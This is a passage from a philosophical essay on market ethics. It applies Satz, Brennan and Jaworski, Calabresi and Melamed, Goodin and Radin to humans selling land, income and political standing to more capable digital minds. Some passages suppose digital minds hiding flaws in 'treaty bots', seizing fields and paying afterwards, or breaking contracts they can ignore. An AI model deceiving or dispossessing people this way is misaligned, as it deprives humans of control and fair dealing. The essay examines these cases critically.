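Debra Satz attacks the second and third premises. In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a reply to Sandel in Boston Review, she accepts that selling destroys a few goods, such as friendship, but otherwise finds no close connection between how people value a good and whether they trade it. A religious person can buy a Bible without thinking the price measures its worth. A paid carer can love the children she looks after, and a person can regard food as a basic need and still buy spaghetti.

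Even when a sale shows poor taste, it may not follow that anyone should stop it. Satz mentions people who buy wedding toasts or give cash as presents, and remarks that liberal societies give people the right to be crude. She thinks questions about housing, transport or blood depend largely on facts, such as whether a market would greatly increase supply.

Satz suspects that inequality explains many of the reactions that Sandel attributes to corruption. Her example is a chain of kidney transplants that linked 60 people, in which patients' relatives and friends gave kidneys to strangers so that the patients would receive kidneys in return. This was a form of barter, yet it aroused far less opposition than a kidney market would. Satz thinks the important difference is that no one could buy a place in the chain, so rich and poor took part on equal terms. Her own theory of markets therefore concerns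 harm, vulnerability and equal standing.

The corruption objection requires only that a sale damage a good, so testing whether the sale destroys it is too strict. None of the three human claims would pass that test, because a bought vote still counts in the election, a bought field still grows wheat, and a bought income still pays the bills. But a sale can damage a good that survives it. If half of a town's residents have sold their votes, the town still holds elections, but the results reflect the residents' views less accurately.

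Anderson also makes an argument relevant to super-beneficiaries: as Rondel quotes her, a market cannot be called more efficient if it changes the qualities of the goods it provides. The energy from a field is the same before and after a sale, so it makes sense to compare what a human and a digital mind would get out of it. But a citizen who sells political standing gives up a part in a shared undertaking, and the buyer acquires power over other people, so we cannot simply say that the same good has passed to someone who makes better use of it.

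### Brennan and Jaworski's thesis

In *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, a chapter of *Markets without Limits* (2016), Brennan and Jaworski argue that if a person may have, use and dispose of a thing for free, the person may also buy and sell it, except in special circumstances. They argue that a market never makes a permissible act wrong, although it can make a wrong act worse. A market in murder, for example, would probably lead to more murders.

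Brennan and Jaworski accept two kinds of limit on what people may sell. Nobody may sell things that nobody may have, such as child pornography. Circumstances can also make an ordinary sale wrong, as when a customer says he wants a baseball bat to beat his girlfriend to death. But they deny that there are things people may own or do but may never sell. In the next chapter, *What the Commodification Debate Is and Is Not About*, they imagine a book called *The Moral Limits of Hats*, which argues that it is wrong to lie, cheat or steal while wearing a hat, although these acts are just as wrong without one.

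They apply the thesis to votes without hesitation. If Mary may vote for a party for free, she may accept 100 dollars to do so. They do not know whether a person may voluntarily become someone's slave for life, but they argue that if it is wrong, doing it for free is just as wrong as doing it for a million dollars.

Brennan and Jaworski defend the thesis by answering objections to particular markets one at a time, rather than by resting it on a general theory of property. They deny that owning a thing logically includes the right to sell it, and they say they do not hold libertarian political views. In an essay with the same title, published by Cato Unbound, they explain how a critic could prove them wrong. The critic must find something that people may have or exchange for free but not for money, and then show that no way of designing the market would remove the problem.

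### Whether the meaning of money can change

Brennan and Jaworski read much of Anderson's and Sandel's work as a semiotic objection, the claim that selling a good is wrong because of what the sale expresses. Selling a kidney, for instance, might express the idea that the human body is a piece of meat. To isolate this claim, they set aside exploitation, harm and any other problems a kidney market might have.

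Brennan and Jaworski reply that what a payment expresses depends on convention. Among the Merina of Madagascar, they report, it is disrespectful for a husband not to pay his wife after sex. People in the West tend to regard money as cold and impersonal, but according to the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, Americans in the late nineteenth century did not think of gifts of money that way. Since conventions differ, people can judge them by their results. About 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney when Brennan and Jaworski wrote their Cato Unbound essay, and they believed that a market could easily supply enough. In their view, Americans who find kidney sales degrading should change what such sales mean to them. In an abstract of *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, they go further and suggest that a useful market can give people reason to judge the code that condemns it immoral.

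Suppose that people in some valley think it shameful to sell ancestral land to machines, but the land would produce 120 times as much well-being in digital hands. If Brennan and Jaworski are right, and if digital well-being counts, then the custom sacrifices a great deal of well-being and people ought to drop it. This reason would grow stronger as the buyers became more efficient at turning land into well-being. Brennan and Jaworski do not discuss such buyers, and their test concerns what sales mean, not what rights people have, so it gives nobody permission to seize the valley. But it would leave the owners with hardly any reason to refuse on the basis of what the sale would mean.

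Rondel points out that the test can also count against markets. If people should change customs that have bad results, they may have to give up a custom of selling as well as a custom of refusing to sell. A society that had come to see selling votes to digital minds as normal might find that it could no longer protect itself, and would then have good reason to make such sales shameful again.

### The critics of the thesis

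Several philosophers have replied that Brennan and Jaworski refute a view that hardly anyone holds. James Stacey Taylor has argued this at greatest length. Taylor's 2016 post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *Commentary on Markets Without Limits*, announced an article arguing that Brennan and Jaworski's book contains three distinct theses and that two of them are open to counterexamples. *Satz and Semiotics* (2020) argues that Satz never made the semiotic objection they attribute to her. *Markets with Limits* (2022) adds that almost nobody believes there are goods that people may give away but must never sell. Taylor also doubts that anybody condemns a sale solely because of what it communicates.

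Taylor agrees with Brennan and Jaworski that markets have no fixed meaning, but disagrees with them about what the critics of markets were arguing. For example, Brennan and Jaworski say Sandel thinks people may hold a place in a queue for free but may not sell it. Taylor reads Sandel as questioning the economists' claim that selling places in queues makes people better off overall, which is a claim about consequences.

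Koplin reads the whole debate in a similar way. He argues that Anderson, Sandel, Satz and Walzer all object to certain markets because those markets threaten human interests, and that symbolism matters only because people are affected when it changes. Sandel worries that paid blood donation will displace unpaid donation, which gives strangers a sense of obligation to one another. He opposes vote sales because he thinks people need to take part in politics to live well.

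Sandel calls the corruption argument intrinsic, but he explains that he means only that fairer bargaining conditions cannot answer it. An argument can be intrinsic in that sense and still depend on what people would lose, not just on what the sale means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013, revised August 2025) gives a fair summary, which is that objections based on symbolism alone are unconvincing because symbols vary between cultures, but many sales do both symbolic and other harm.

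Koplin's reading makes the corruption objection stronger, but it creates a difficulty when the buyers are digital minds, because they would have interests too and Koplin writes only about human ones. If a sale is wrong because it sets back the interests of the seller or other humans, a utilitarian will ask how much the buyers gain and cite the ratio of 120 to 1 again. To answer this, a defender of the objection must say that some human interests are important enough to support rights, which larger gains elsewhere do not cancel. The argument then rests mostly on those rights, and corruption helps to explain why people have them.

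Rondel grants that the meaning of money can change, but thinks that Brennan and Jaworski should have examined the meaning of the goods. To show how little follows from the changeable meaning of money, he imagines them defending a different thesis, "Lotteries Without Limits". They observe that attitudes to lotteries also vary, and infer that anything may be distributed by lottery, including sexual partners. The example is weaker than it looks, because the obvious problem with allotting sexual partners is that they have not consented. A lottery for judgeships would have been a better example, since everyone could consent to it and it would still be a poor way to choose judges.

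Rondel also doubts the evidence from Madagascar. The good that the Merina exchange for money may differ from what a Western couple would recognize as respectful sex, so the example may not show one good with two meanings. Like Agmon, he distinguishes single exchanges from an established market. If terrorists would defuse their bombs only in return for a surrogacy contract with a willing woman, most people would allow the contract, but they could still oppose a surrogacy industry.

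Dan Layman accepts that symbols are conventional but thinks some objections survive. In an abstract quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Some Commentary on the Semiotics of Markets* (2016), Layman argues that certain transactions embody a morally inappropriate stance toward a good, which is different from symbolizing one. For example, an official who takes bribes treats public power as private property, even in a country where everyone regards bribes as a courtesy.

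Sparks, in *Can't Buy Me Love*, looks for a meaning in buying that no convention can change. Anyone who buys a thing expresses a preference for it over the alternatives. For some goods, one alternative is a closely related good that nobody can buy. A politician can buy a ballot, for example, but not the approval a voter gives by freely supporting a candidate. A politician who could seek approval but buys ballots year after year shows a preference for the ballots. Sparks thinks this preference is wrong because the connection between votes and approval is worth keeping.

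The politician can answer that approval would be very welcome but might not be enough to win. Sparks concedes that a single purchase may therefore express nothing objectionable. He argues instead that a society that allows a market in votes shows too little concern for real approval, even if a particular sale does no damage. He compares this to dropping a bowling ball from a fourth-floor window and happening to hit nobody.

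Sparks's argument distinguishes between the human claims more sharply than the other replies do. It applies well to a digital mind that pays human voters when it could try to persuade them. It does not apply to a field or an income, because each is the same whether its owner gives it away or sells it. The right to govern a territory is more like a vote, since a government that bought its position might lack the approval of the people it governs.

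### The gift test

Brennan and Jaworski's thesis supplies a useful test, even for those who reject it. Before asking whether a human may sell a digital mind an entitlement, one can ask whether the human may give it away. If the gift would be wrong, the fault lies in the transfer itself, not in the payment.

Selling a vote can mean permanently giving up the right to vote or casting a single ballot as the buyer wishes. Most people would object to the first even if the citizen received nothing for it, so the money is not the problem there. But a citizen may cast her ballot for a candidate to please a friend, and many people think she may not do so for cash. If they are right, this is an exception to the thesis that what may be given may be sold, and Anderson, Sandel and Sparks offer explanations of it. Brennan and Jaworski would say that she may take the cash if she could properly vote for that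 candidate anyway.

The test can mislead when payment removes what is wrong with the gift. Parents with young children should not give away the family's only house, but they may sell it for enough to buy another. Likewise, it might be wrong for someone to give a digital mind their whole income and go hungry, but acceptable to exchange it for something that feeds them just as reliably. A wrongful gift therefore does not prove that the matching sale is wrong, only that if the sale is wrong, something other than the payment makes it wrong.

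People also part with things more often when they are paid. Hardly anyone would give a farm to a digital mind, but thousands might sell one, and that many transfers would be harder for a district to survive than a single gift. Brennan and Jaworski would treat this as a problem of market design. The law could cap the share of land that digital minds may buy in a district, or give sellers a right to buy their land back.

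Critics of a market may reasonably ask whether such a design would work in practice. Brennan and Jaworski suggest that there are at least 2,187 kinds of market for any good, and expect critics to show that none of them would be acceptable. Koplin objects that this puts the whole burden of proof on critics, since defenders do not have to show that any of these markets is realistic. The burden seems especially misplaced when a sale is permanent, because nobody can try one design and then another.

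Any design also needs someone to enforce it. If the buyers ignore a cap, humans who have sold their fields can still go to court or press for a new law, but those who have transferred their political standing have given the buyers control over the courts and the law, and so the power to rewrite the terms of the sale. They would be in the same position if they had given their standing away.

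## Satz on equal standing and noxious markets

Debra Satz would object to humans selling their political standing to digital minds because the sellers would afterwards depend on the buyers' goodwill. Her objection would hold regardless of what a vote means or how people ought to value it. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she judges a market largely by what it does to the relations between people. She points out that two people who disagree about what a good means may still dislike the same market.

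Satz also disagrees with egalitarians who would make incomes fair and then let people trade almost anything. They have a good argument, which she illustrates with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. During a petrol shortage, a government gives every family coupons that it may use but not sell. A poor family without a car would like to sell its coupons to buy food, and a rich family would like to buy them, so the ban makes both worse off. A human who may not sell an entitlement to a digital mind could make the same complaint. Satz replies that money cannot replace every good. A large cheque does not make an adult who never went to school a competent voter or juror, even if he would rather have the cheque.

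### The four parameters

In Satz's sense, two people have equal standing when each sees the other as someone with independent claims and can press their own claims without the other's permission. Neither has to beg or put up with being pushed around. Equal standing requires legal rights and specific resources, such as a certain level of education. Ordinary markets often help, since a customer with money does not need the baker's favour.

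In *Noxious Markets*, the central chapter of her book, Satz describes four parameters that can make a market noxious. Weak agency and extreme vulnerability concern the market's source, meaning the condition of the people who enter it. Extreme harm to individuals and extreme harm to society concern its outcome.

People have weak agency when they know too little about what they are trading or the consequences of the trade. This is more likely when those consequences come long after the agreement. Agency is also weak when someone else does the trading, such as when parents send a child to work or a government sells a rainforest that later generations would have wanted. In these cases, consent no longer justifies the result.

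Extreme vulnerability means that one side cannot realistically refuse. A desperately poor person may sell an asset at a price that nobody with a decent alternative would accept. Vulnerability can also come from having very few suppliers, or from needing the good much more than the other side does. Satz mentions a famine in Bangladesh in which the price of rice rose above what the poor could afford, while richer households were safe because their tenants paid them in rice.

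Satz considers harm to a person extreme when it leaves their basic interests unmet. Following the economist Amartya Sen, she divides these interests into welfare interests, which concern how well a person's life goes, and agency interests, which concern having a part in the decisions that affect it. A benign dictator could satisfy all of someone's basic welfare interests and none of their agency interests.

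A market does extreme harm to society when it destroys the conditions people need to deal with one another as equals. Bonded labour, in which people work off a debt under the lender's control, does this directly. Other markets may do it slowly by training people to be servile.

A high score on one parameter can be enough to make a market noxious. Satz uses the trade in diamonds that fund civil wars to show how little the meaning of a good may matter. People object to this trade because thousands die and most of the victims had no say in it, and that objection doesn't depend on any theory about diamonds.

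Satz takes her starting point for extreme harm, that a market leaves someone destitute, from the economist Ravi Kanbur. In *On Obnoxious Markets*, Kanbur (2001) tries to explain popular outrage at some markets while staying as close as possible to standard welfare economics. The three features he uses are extreme outcomes, weak agency and inequality between the parties. Of the nine markets he scores, those in toxic waste, body parts and child prostitution are high on all three, blood is high only on inequality, and soft drugs are high on none. He has no separate category for damage to equal standing. That omission hardly affects his examples, where someone usually ends up poor, injured or dead, but it matters a great deal when the sellers are rich.

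### Lifeboats on the Titanic

Schelling also supplied Satz with her best-known case. He wrote that the Titanic had enough lifeboats for first class and that steerage passengers were expected to go down with the ship. Satz treats this as a market in which passengers could buy a ticket with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. (No ticket on the real ship carried such a guarantee, so the case is better read as a thought experiment.)

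Satz rates this market high on weak agency, because the passengers believed the ship could not sink, and high on harm to individuals, because those without lifeboat places drowned. An egalitarian who cares mainly about income would also call the poor vulnerable, because they could not afford a safer ticket.

Satz then removes both sources of trouble by supposing that everyone can afford first class and knows the risk, but some passengers prefer to save the money. People are allowed to climb mountains and jump out of aeroplanes, and Satz does not think that protecting adults from their own choices is a strong reason to stop these passengers. She still objects, because if the ship sinks, the people in the boats have to decide whether to push swimmers away, sell them a seat or take them aboard as personal slaves. Employers could also require their staff to travel without a lifeboat place or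 lose their jobs. Both situations come under harm to society, the parameter that still applies when everyone is rich and well informed.

A law forbidding employers to make this demand might not be enough, because such pressure can be hard to prevent once a right is for sale. The economist Fleurbaey (2011), reviewing the book for *Œconomia*, repeats one of Satz's examples, in which poor people in India were refused credit unless they offered their organs as collateral. People who never wanted to sell an organ became worse off because others could. If humans could sell their political standing to digital minds, lenders might ask for it as collateral too.

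### The Summers memo

The second case is a memo by Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, which reached *The Economist* in 1992. Summers asked his colleagues whether the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. He argued that illness from pollution costs less where wages are low, because sick workers lose less pay. He added that the first pollution in a clean place probably does little harm, and that people want cleaner surroundings as they get richer. He called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable", and Satz and Kanbur agree.

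Satz finds three of her parameters in the proposed trade. The poor countries are vulnerable, since they might refuse the waste or demand better terms if they were richer. Agency is weak because many of their governments are corrupt and even honest leaders may not know what the waste will do in fifty years. The harm to individuals could be extreme, since people, including some not yet born, may fall ill or die. Satz finds it hard to connect the trade directly with the fourth parameter, harm to society, though she wonders whether people who export waste they would not store at home respect the people who receive it.

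Someone can object to the memo and still accept a market in pollution permits within the United States, so the objection does not depend on what pollution means. Satz also takes up Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson's point that showing that each country gains is a "cheat" when the people living beside the dump may lose.

The argument that land should go to super-beneficiaries because they would get the most well-being from it resembles Summers's argument that waste should go where it costs least. Hausman and McPherson's point also applies here. A government might sell a province to digital minds for a price that makes the average citizen richer, while the people who live in the province lose their homes. For them, as for a minority outvoted on a sale, the transfer would be closer to a compensated taking.

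### When to regulate and when to ban

Calling a market noxious does not commit Satz to banning it. The remedy should fit the parameter, with information where agency is weak, and redistribution or another way of getting the good where people are vulnerable. A ban may also fail to achieve its purpose. Kanbur points out that hard drugs and child prostitution are already illegal in many places, and that an underground market can be more dangerous and more unequal than a legal one. A ban on child labor can also leave a poor family worse off by taking away the child's wages. Kanbur would add safety nets, information and above all redistribution, because desperate trades will continue as long as severe inequality does.

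Satz thinks a ban is needed when a market is incompatible with equal standing itself, as in voluntary slavery, or with equality among citizens, as in the sale of votes. She also gives a reason to block some sales that look harmless one at a time. When many poor parents send their children to work, adult wages fall, and then other parents have to send theirs. A ban on child labour removes one option but restores another that the parents may value more, living on adult wages.

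A buyout could work the same way. If most farmers in a district sold to digital minds, the grain merchant and the vet might close, and the remaining farmers would have to sell too. But this supports a ban only if the sales remove an option that people need. If farmers can easily move to an equally good district, limiting the speed of sales might be enough.

### A buyout with poor sellers and with rich ones

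Imagine that a group of digital minds offers each adult in a valley a lump sum for their land, guaranteed income and political standing, all permanently. In the first version the harvest has failed, the residents are in debt and the buyers offer two years' wages. In the second version each resident already has ten million dollars and the buyers offer a hundred million more. Satz does not discuss such buyers, but her parameters give roughly these scores:

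| Parameter | Poor sellers | Very rich sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agency (source) | High | High, unless the sellers have advisers who can match the buyers |
| Extreme vulnerability (source) | High | Low as regards need, but perhaps high as regards understanding |
| Extreme harm to individuals (outcome) | High | Low for welfare, high for agency |
| Extreme harm to society (outcome) | High | High if the sellers must live under the buyers' rule |

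The first version resembles the distress sales that Kanbur describes in drought-stricken regions, where the poorest people sell their land and livestock. The rich gradually accumulate what the poor owned even when there are many buyers, and the sales are worse when there is only one.

In the second version the residents can easily refuse, and welfare is a much smaller worry. Kanbur remarks that a billionaire who loses millions on the stock market has not suffered an extreme outcome. But rich people can still ruin themselves. Kanbur quotes the economist G. L. S. Shackle on the young man who squanders a fortune although he knows he will regret it, because nobody can feel tomorrow's hunger today. A guaranteed annual payment would protect a seller from this better than a lump sum.

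But a payment is secure only while the legal order protecting it lasts. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and confiscations remain as frequent as they have been historically, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. Someone who had sold their political standing would enter these upheavals with money but have no say in the settlements that followed.

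Money may not close the gap in understanding either. A rich seller can hire excellent lawyers, but they may be as far behind the buyers as the seller is. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties build to enforce an agreement. If the parties build one together, the less capable side may miss a flaw that the other has hidden in it. It would be safer for the less capable side to design the bot and the more capable side to inspect it, but this works only if humans can design one that is good enough. Rich sellers might have adequate agency if they had AI advisers that they had good reason to trust. Without such advisers, the hundred million dollars would be weak evidence that the residents knew what they were agreeing to.

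Kanbur would probably not call the second buyout obnoxious, because he counts weak agency and inequality mainly when they make a terrible outcome more likely. Satz, unlike Kanbur, has a reason to object, because the residents would be rich but could no longer press a claim against their new rulers without the rulers' permission. This is the position of people under the benign dictator, who meets their basic welfare interests but not their agency interests.

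A millionaire who settles in a foreign country also has no vote there, and nobody thinks of them as a servant. But the millionaire can use independent courts and go home to a country where they are still a citizen. Residents of the valley would be similarly placed only if they kept a right to sue and had somewhere else to go. The damage that selling political standing does to equal standing therefore depends on what the sellers keep.

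The valley's offer combines things that are better judged separately. Fleurbaey suggests applying Satz's parameters to individual trades as well as to whole markets, since even the market for food includes some bad trades. A rich resident's sale of one field passes this test easily, but the permanent sale of political standing does not. Fleurbaey also notes that economic theories of fair allocation would make any market suspect if the parties start with unequal wealth. Almost any trade with a very rich digital mind would then be suspect, including the sale of a painting. Satz avoids this result by requiring that vulnerability or harm be extreme.

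### Equal standing with far more capable minds

Satz argues mainly from what citizens of a democracy owe one another. She follows the sociologist T. H. Marshall, who held that full citizenship requires political rights, civil rights and a decent minimum of economic welfare. All these citizens are human, so applying the argument to digital minds requires another step in the reasoning.

If half the adults in a human community sold their political standing, they would become inferior to the neighbours who kept theirs. Satz could object to this even if the buyers were not minds at all. But if everyone sold at the same time, no human would rank below another, and a critic of the sale would have to show that standing in relation to the buyers matters. The best argument for this is that Satz objects to dependence on another's will, and someone who has to beg a machine for a favour is no less dependent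 than someone who has to beg a human.

Work on animals helps show what could go wrong with the extension. Magaña and Cass, in *Relational equality and the status of animals*, discuss three obstacles to including animals in an ideal of equal relations. Animals cannot treat us as equals in return, they may not understand that they rank below us, and many people deny that they are our moral equals. The first two should not arise between humans and digital minds that can make promises and answer complaints, and humans certainly understand what it is to rank below someone.

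Moral equality is the harder problem, because digital minds might have higher moral status than humans. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-patients". Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, finds some support for the view that all beings past a certain threshold are moral equals, since we do not give extra moral weight to people who are more rational than others. But he also allows that some minds might have a morally important capacity that humans lack and cannot imagine.

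If super-patients existed, equal relations with them might still be possible. Magaña and Cass report that Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Relational egalitarianism and moral unequals*, argue that relational equality does not imply moral equality. As a fallback for those who disagree, Magaña and Cass suggest giving each being a social status in proportion to its moral status. This would improve the position of most animals, but it would justify a lower rank for humans among super-patients.

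Some forms of equality also require a way of counting persons. Schwitzgebel imagines a mind that can split into a hundred copies and later merge, and doubts that it is any definite number of persons. Satz's basic notion of equal standing still applies here, because a human can press a claim against such a mind without knowing how many persons it contains. But nobody can distribute equal shares of political power without a count.

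Differences in ability need not prevent equal standing. A chess champion and a person who left school at fourteen can each sue the other without the other's consent. But they rely on courts and police that neither of them controls. If digital minds ran every court and police force, human claims would succeed only as long as the digital minds allowed it. Equal standing between humans and much more capable minds therefore makes sense as an ideal, but it would need institutions that the stronger side could not shut down. No one yet knows whether such institutions can be built, and it would be unwise to sell political standing permanently before finding out.

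### Whether a floor is enough

In the Titanic case, Satz thinks a guaranteed minimum would prevent the worst outcome. If every passenger had a lifeboat place, nobody would have to beg for one, and the rich could still have better cabins. For some other goods, such as schooling and political influence, she thinks large inequalities above the minimum can also make it hard for people to regard one another as equals.

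Bengtson and Nielsen, in *Relational Justice*, distinguish equal standing from sufficient standing more sharply. On one view they describe, people need only relate as "sufficients", meaning that each treats the others as persons with dignity whose lives matter as much as anyone's. They test this view by comparing a society where people treat everyone, including themselves, as beasts with one where everyone respects everyone else's basic dignity but the educated and the beautiful look down on the rest. The first society is more equal but clearly worse, so equality cannot be all that matters. They conclude that some relationships call for equality and others only for sufficient standing.

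On this kind of mixed view, a human selling wheat to a digital mind would need only sufficient standing, meaning enough to refuse, complain and enforce the contract. Humans and digital minds who made laws together would need something closer to equality. But Bengtson and Nielsen define even sufficient standing as including equal moral worth, so it would not protect humans from a digital mind that sincerely believed itself to be a super-patient.

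Satz also gives a practical reason for wanting more than a floor, taken from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. A captain who is sure of a place in the lifeboat may steer a riskier course than one who will go down with the ship. Wolff cites research by John Adams on a rule that made seat belts compulsory for drivers but not for passengers. At first more passengers died, apparently because drivers felt safer and took more risks.

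Digital minds with backups in several places would be much like a captain with a guaranteed seat. They would not breathe the air or drink the water, so they could neglect both with little harm to themselves. A contract might promise every human clean air, a home and an income for life, but the minds bound by it would lose little by breaking it. Human sellers would be safer if they kept some power to enforce the contract, or if the buyers also stood to lose something when the air became polluted.

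## When payment follows a taking instead of a sale

Suppose a group of digital minds occupies a farmer's field without waiting for the farmer to accept its offer, pays ten times the market price into the farmer's account and announces that nobody has lost anything. Walzer, Anderson, Sandel and Satz wrote mainly about trades between willing parties, so not all of their arguments apply here.

The coercion objection applies easily because the farmer never agreed, so there is no need to judge how free the agreement was. Satz's worry about dependence applies too, since a person whose property others may take at a set price keeps it only as long as they choose not to take it. The corruption objection and Brennan and Jaworski's reply to it both concern sales, so neither settles anything about takings. The remaining question is whether payment can make up for the lack of consent.

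### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguished three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must persuade its holder to sell. Under a liability rule, an outsider may take or destroy it without asking but must pay a sum that a court or official sets. Under a rule of inalienability, the law forbids a transfer even between willing parties. All three can apply to the same house. Its owner may refuse a neighbour's offer, the state may take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and a sale the owner signed while too drunk to understand it is void.

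In these terms, a buyout falls under a property rule, a compensated taking under a liability rule, and a blocked exchange under a rule of inalienability. A ban on sales therefore does not by itself protect against takings. Many countries forbid citizens to sell their votes but take the vote away from convicted prisoners. Someone who has shown that political standing should not be for sale still has to show that a legislature run by digital minds may not take it away and pay compensation.

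Liability rules are useful when bargaining is expensive. If a railway company needs strips of land from a thousand owners, each owner can hold out for a very high price, and a liability rule lets the company build without negotiating with each one. The land goes to whoever values it most, measured by willingness to pay. But rich super-beneficiaries might outbid humans for nearly everything, and a general liability rule would then let them take it.

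### Damages and prices

Money paid after a taking may be damages for a wrong or the price of a permitted act, even if the sum is the same. Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) defined a price as money people must pay to do what the law permits, and a sanction as a burden the law imposes for doing what it forbids.

Suppose a town charges a tannery 100 dollars for each barrel of waste it pours into the river. The eleventh barrel costs the same as the tenth. If the town instead sets a limit of ten barrels and fines anyone who exceeds it 50,000 dollars, the cost jumps at the eleventh barrel. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a short summary of Cooter's article, suggests that this jump reinforces most people's habit of obeying reasonable laws. Replacing the sanction with a price removes the jump.

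Damages for wrongful death show how the law can require payment for an act without permitting it. Suppose a lorry driver carelessly kills a woman, and a court orders the driver's firm to pay her family two million dollars. The legal history in Radin's *Compensation and Commensurability* (1993) suggests that such sums were never meant to measure what a life is worth. Under early common law, a victim's claim ended when she died. Later, some statutes let relatives recover what she could have claimed for her own conscious suffering, and others let them claim for their own losses, at first only financial ones such as her wages. Many American states now also compensate relatives for the loss of her company, but the traditional rule allows nothing for the death itself.

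After the firm pays, killing is still illegal. The firm cannot deposit another two million dollars and kill somebody else, and a person who kills on purpose goes to prison however much the family receives. If a legislature instead allowed anyone to end a life for twenty million dollars, bereaved families would receive ten times as much, but everyone's survival would depend on nobody choosing to pay.

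Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, gives a similar example in a 1989 essay included in his book *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. Paying 100,000 pounds to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper is different from using that figure beforehand to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying. A government that used the figure this way would be treating the widow's compensation as the price of the soldier.

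Damages might not restrain a very rich taker. A digital mind with billions of dollars could easily pay two million, and might come to see the payment as a price, as some parents did when a day-care centre began to fine them for arriving late. The law would then need something besides money to keep the act forbidden. Goodin points out that courts may already issue an injunction to prevent a harm when the interest at stake is too remote from the market for damages to be adequate.

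Damages also differ from a price because they can carry an apology. Madeleine Hayenhjelm's *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos* distinguishes compensation that expresses regret from compensation that only makes up for a loss. A digital mind with standing permission to take could hardly offer the first kind, because it would be apologizing for something it had a right to do and intended to do again.

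### Goodin on replacing means and displacing ends

Goodin begins by observing that some policies are permissible without compensation, some only with it, and some not even with it. The state owes nothing to the owner of a filthy restaurant it closes, or to a smallpox patient for wages lost in quarantine. He wants to explain why there should be anything the state may not do to people even if it pays them.

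Goodin rejects two common explanations. One is that some losses are infinitely bad, but people almost always accept a tiny sacrifice of one good for a large enough gain in another. The other is that some losses are incommensurable with money, meaning that the two have no common measure. Goodin thinks this second explanation makes hard choices look easy. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Goodin argues that if neither option was better than the other, the student could have tossed a coin.

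Goodin bases his own explanation on a distinction between two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the ends they already have, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation gives them different satisfactions that leave them as well off overall as before, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement.

Existing compensation policies mostly try to replace the means people have lost. An Oxford study in the late 1970s examined eighteen sources of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain and found that only four or five paid anything for pain or lost faculties. Governments give blind people talking books. But Goodin notes that no monogamous society lets a blind man marry two wives to compensate him, although that might make him better off overall.

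This preference looks odd to a welfare economist. If someone is indifferent between two bundles of goods, it should not matter which one they receive as compensation. Goodin replies that people can be indifferent in two ways. One traveller may not care which of two roads to take because both lead to the same town equally fast. Another may not care whether to go to Glasgow or Edinburgh because both are equally amusing. Forcing the second traveller to change roads also changes the destination.

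Goodin gives two reasons why forcing people to change their ends is wrong. A person's life is more coherent if they can carry their projects through, and people should be free to choose their projects for themselves. The first reason is weaker, since some people like upheaval and others flourish after a disaster. To illustrate the second, Goodin imagines that someone sells his house at an excellent price without asking him. He might well have agreed to the sale, but the good price does not change the fact that he had no say in it.

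Goodin accepts that people sell irreplaceable things all the time. A painter may sell a unique canvas, and the buyer does no wrong. Goodin objects to forcing the exchange, so his objection counts against compensated takings but not buyouts.

People also insure irreplaceable things differently. Thieves stole a Constable painting worth 100,000 pounds from a church that had insured it for only 2,000. The vicar said the church had never meant to sell the painting and could not have replaced it, so full insurance would have been pointless. Goodin also borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A woman will pay 5,000 dollars for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10 to 5 per cent, which implies that avoiding the disease is worth 100,000 dollars to her (5,000 divided by 0.05). Yet she may sensibly insure only her medical bills, because 100,000 dollars would not give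 her back a healthy breast.

Goodin seems too confident that replacing a person's means removes every complaint. A farmer who receives an identical field next door can go on farming, and one such move may be a small matter. But if digital minds had standing permission to do this, they could move the farmer every year, and nobody would plant an orchard knowing that. Full replacement would have to include land that the farmer could count on keeping as much as the old field.

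### Radin on payment that does not set a price

Radin begins with a person who loses an arm in an accident and receives 100,000 dollars. On what she calls a commodified conception of compensation, the payment equals the value of the arm, as if the injurer had bought it. On a noncommodified conception, no sum is equivalent to the arm, and the payment is redress. It shows the victim that the public takes her rights seriously and that the injurer was at fault.

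American law leans towards the noncommodified conception but does not hold to it consistently. Radin quotes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, which denies that money is the equivalent of peace of mind but then calls damages a "pecuniary return" for suffering. She finds the same disagreement among her students. If a man takes a distant job that pays 100,000 dollars more but means living apart from his wife, many students infer that he values her company at less than that. Many others think this does not follow, and Radin has not found an argument that persuades either group.

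If redress is possible, accepting compensation does not concede that the loss had a price. A community that loses its land to digital minds can accept their money and still say that the digital minds had no right to the land. So people who believe some things are beyond price need not refuse compensation for losing them.

But Radin's account does not fit a very rich payer well. She follows the legal scholar Louis Jaffe in thinking that money can express how serious a wrong was because society values money so highly. She adds that money is the only thing that matters to a company that has done wrong. A payment that the digital minds would never notice could not express how serious the wrong was. They might have to give up something they cared about, such as computing time or the land itself.

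Radin also worries that people may come to see compensation as a price. In a society where people buy most of what they need, regular payments "for" injuries could teach them to think of an unbroken arm as one more commodity. She fears that the fixed schedules researchers have proposed, which link awards to the severity of the injury, might hasten this change. She admits that she does not know how strongly people resist thinking this way. The danger would be greater if takings were frequent and a published tariff covered them all.

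### Raz on friends and money

Joseph Raz gives another reason to doubt that payment makes up for a loss. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he says that people who have friends typically refuse to give them up for money and feel insulted by the offer. He regards these reactions as part of friendship, like listening to a friend in trouble. Someone willing to take the money has some other kind of relationship. Raz says such a person is incapable of having friends, but he does not say that they reason badly.

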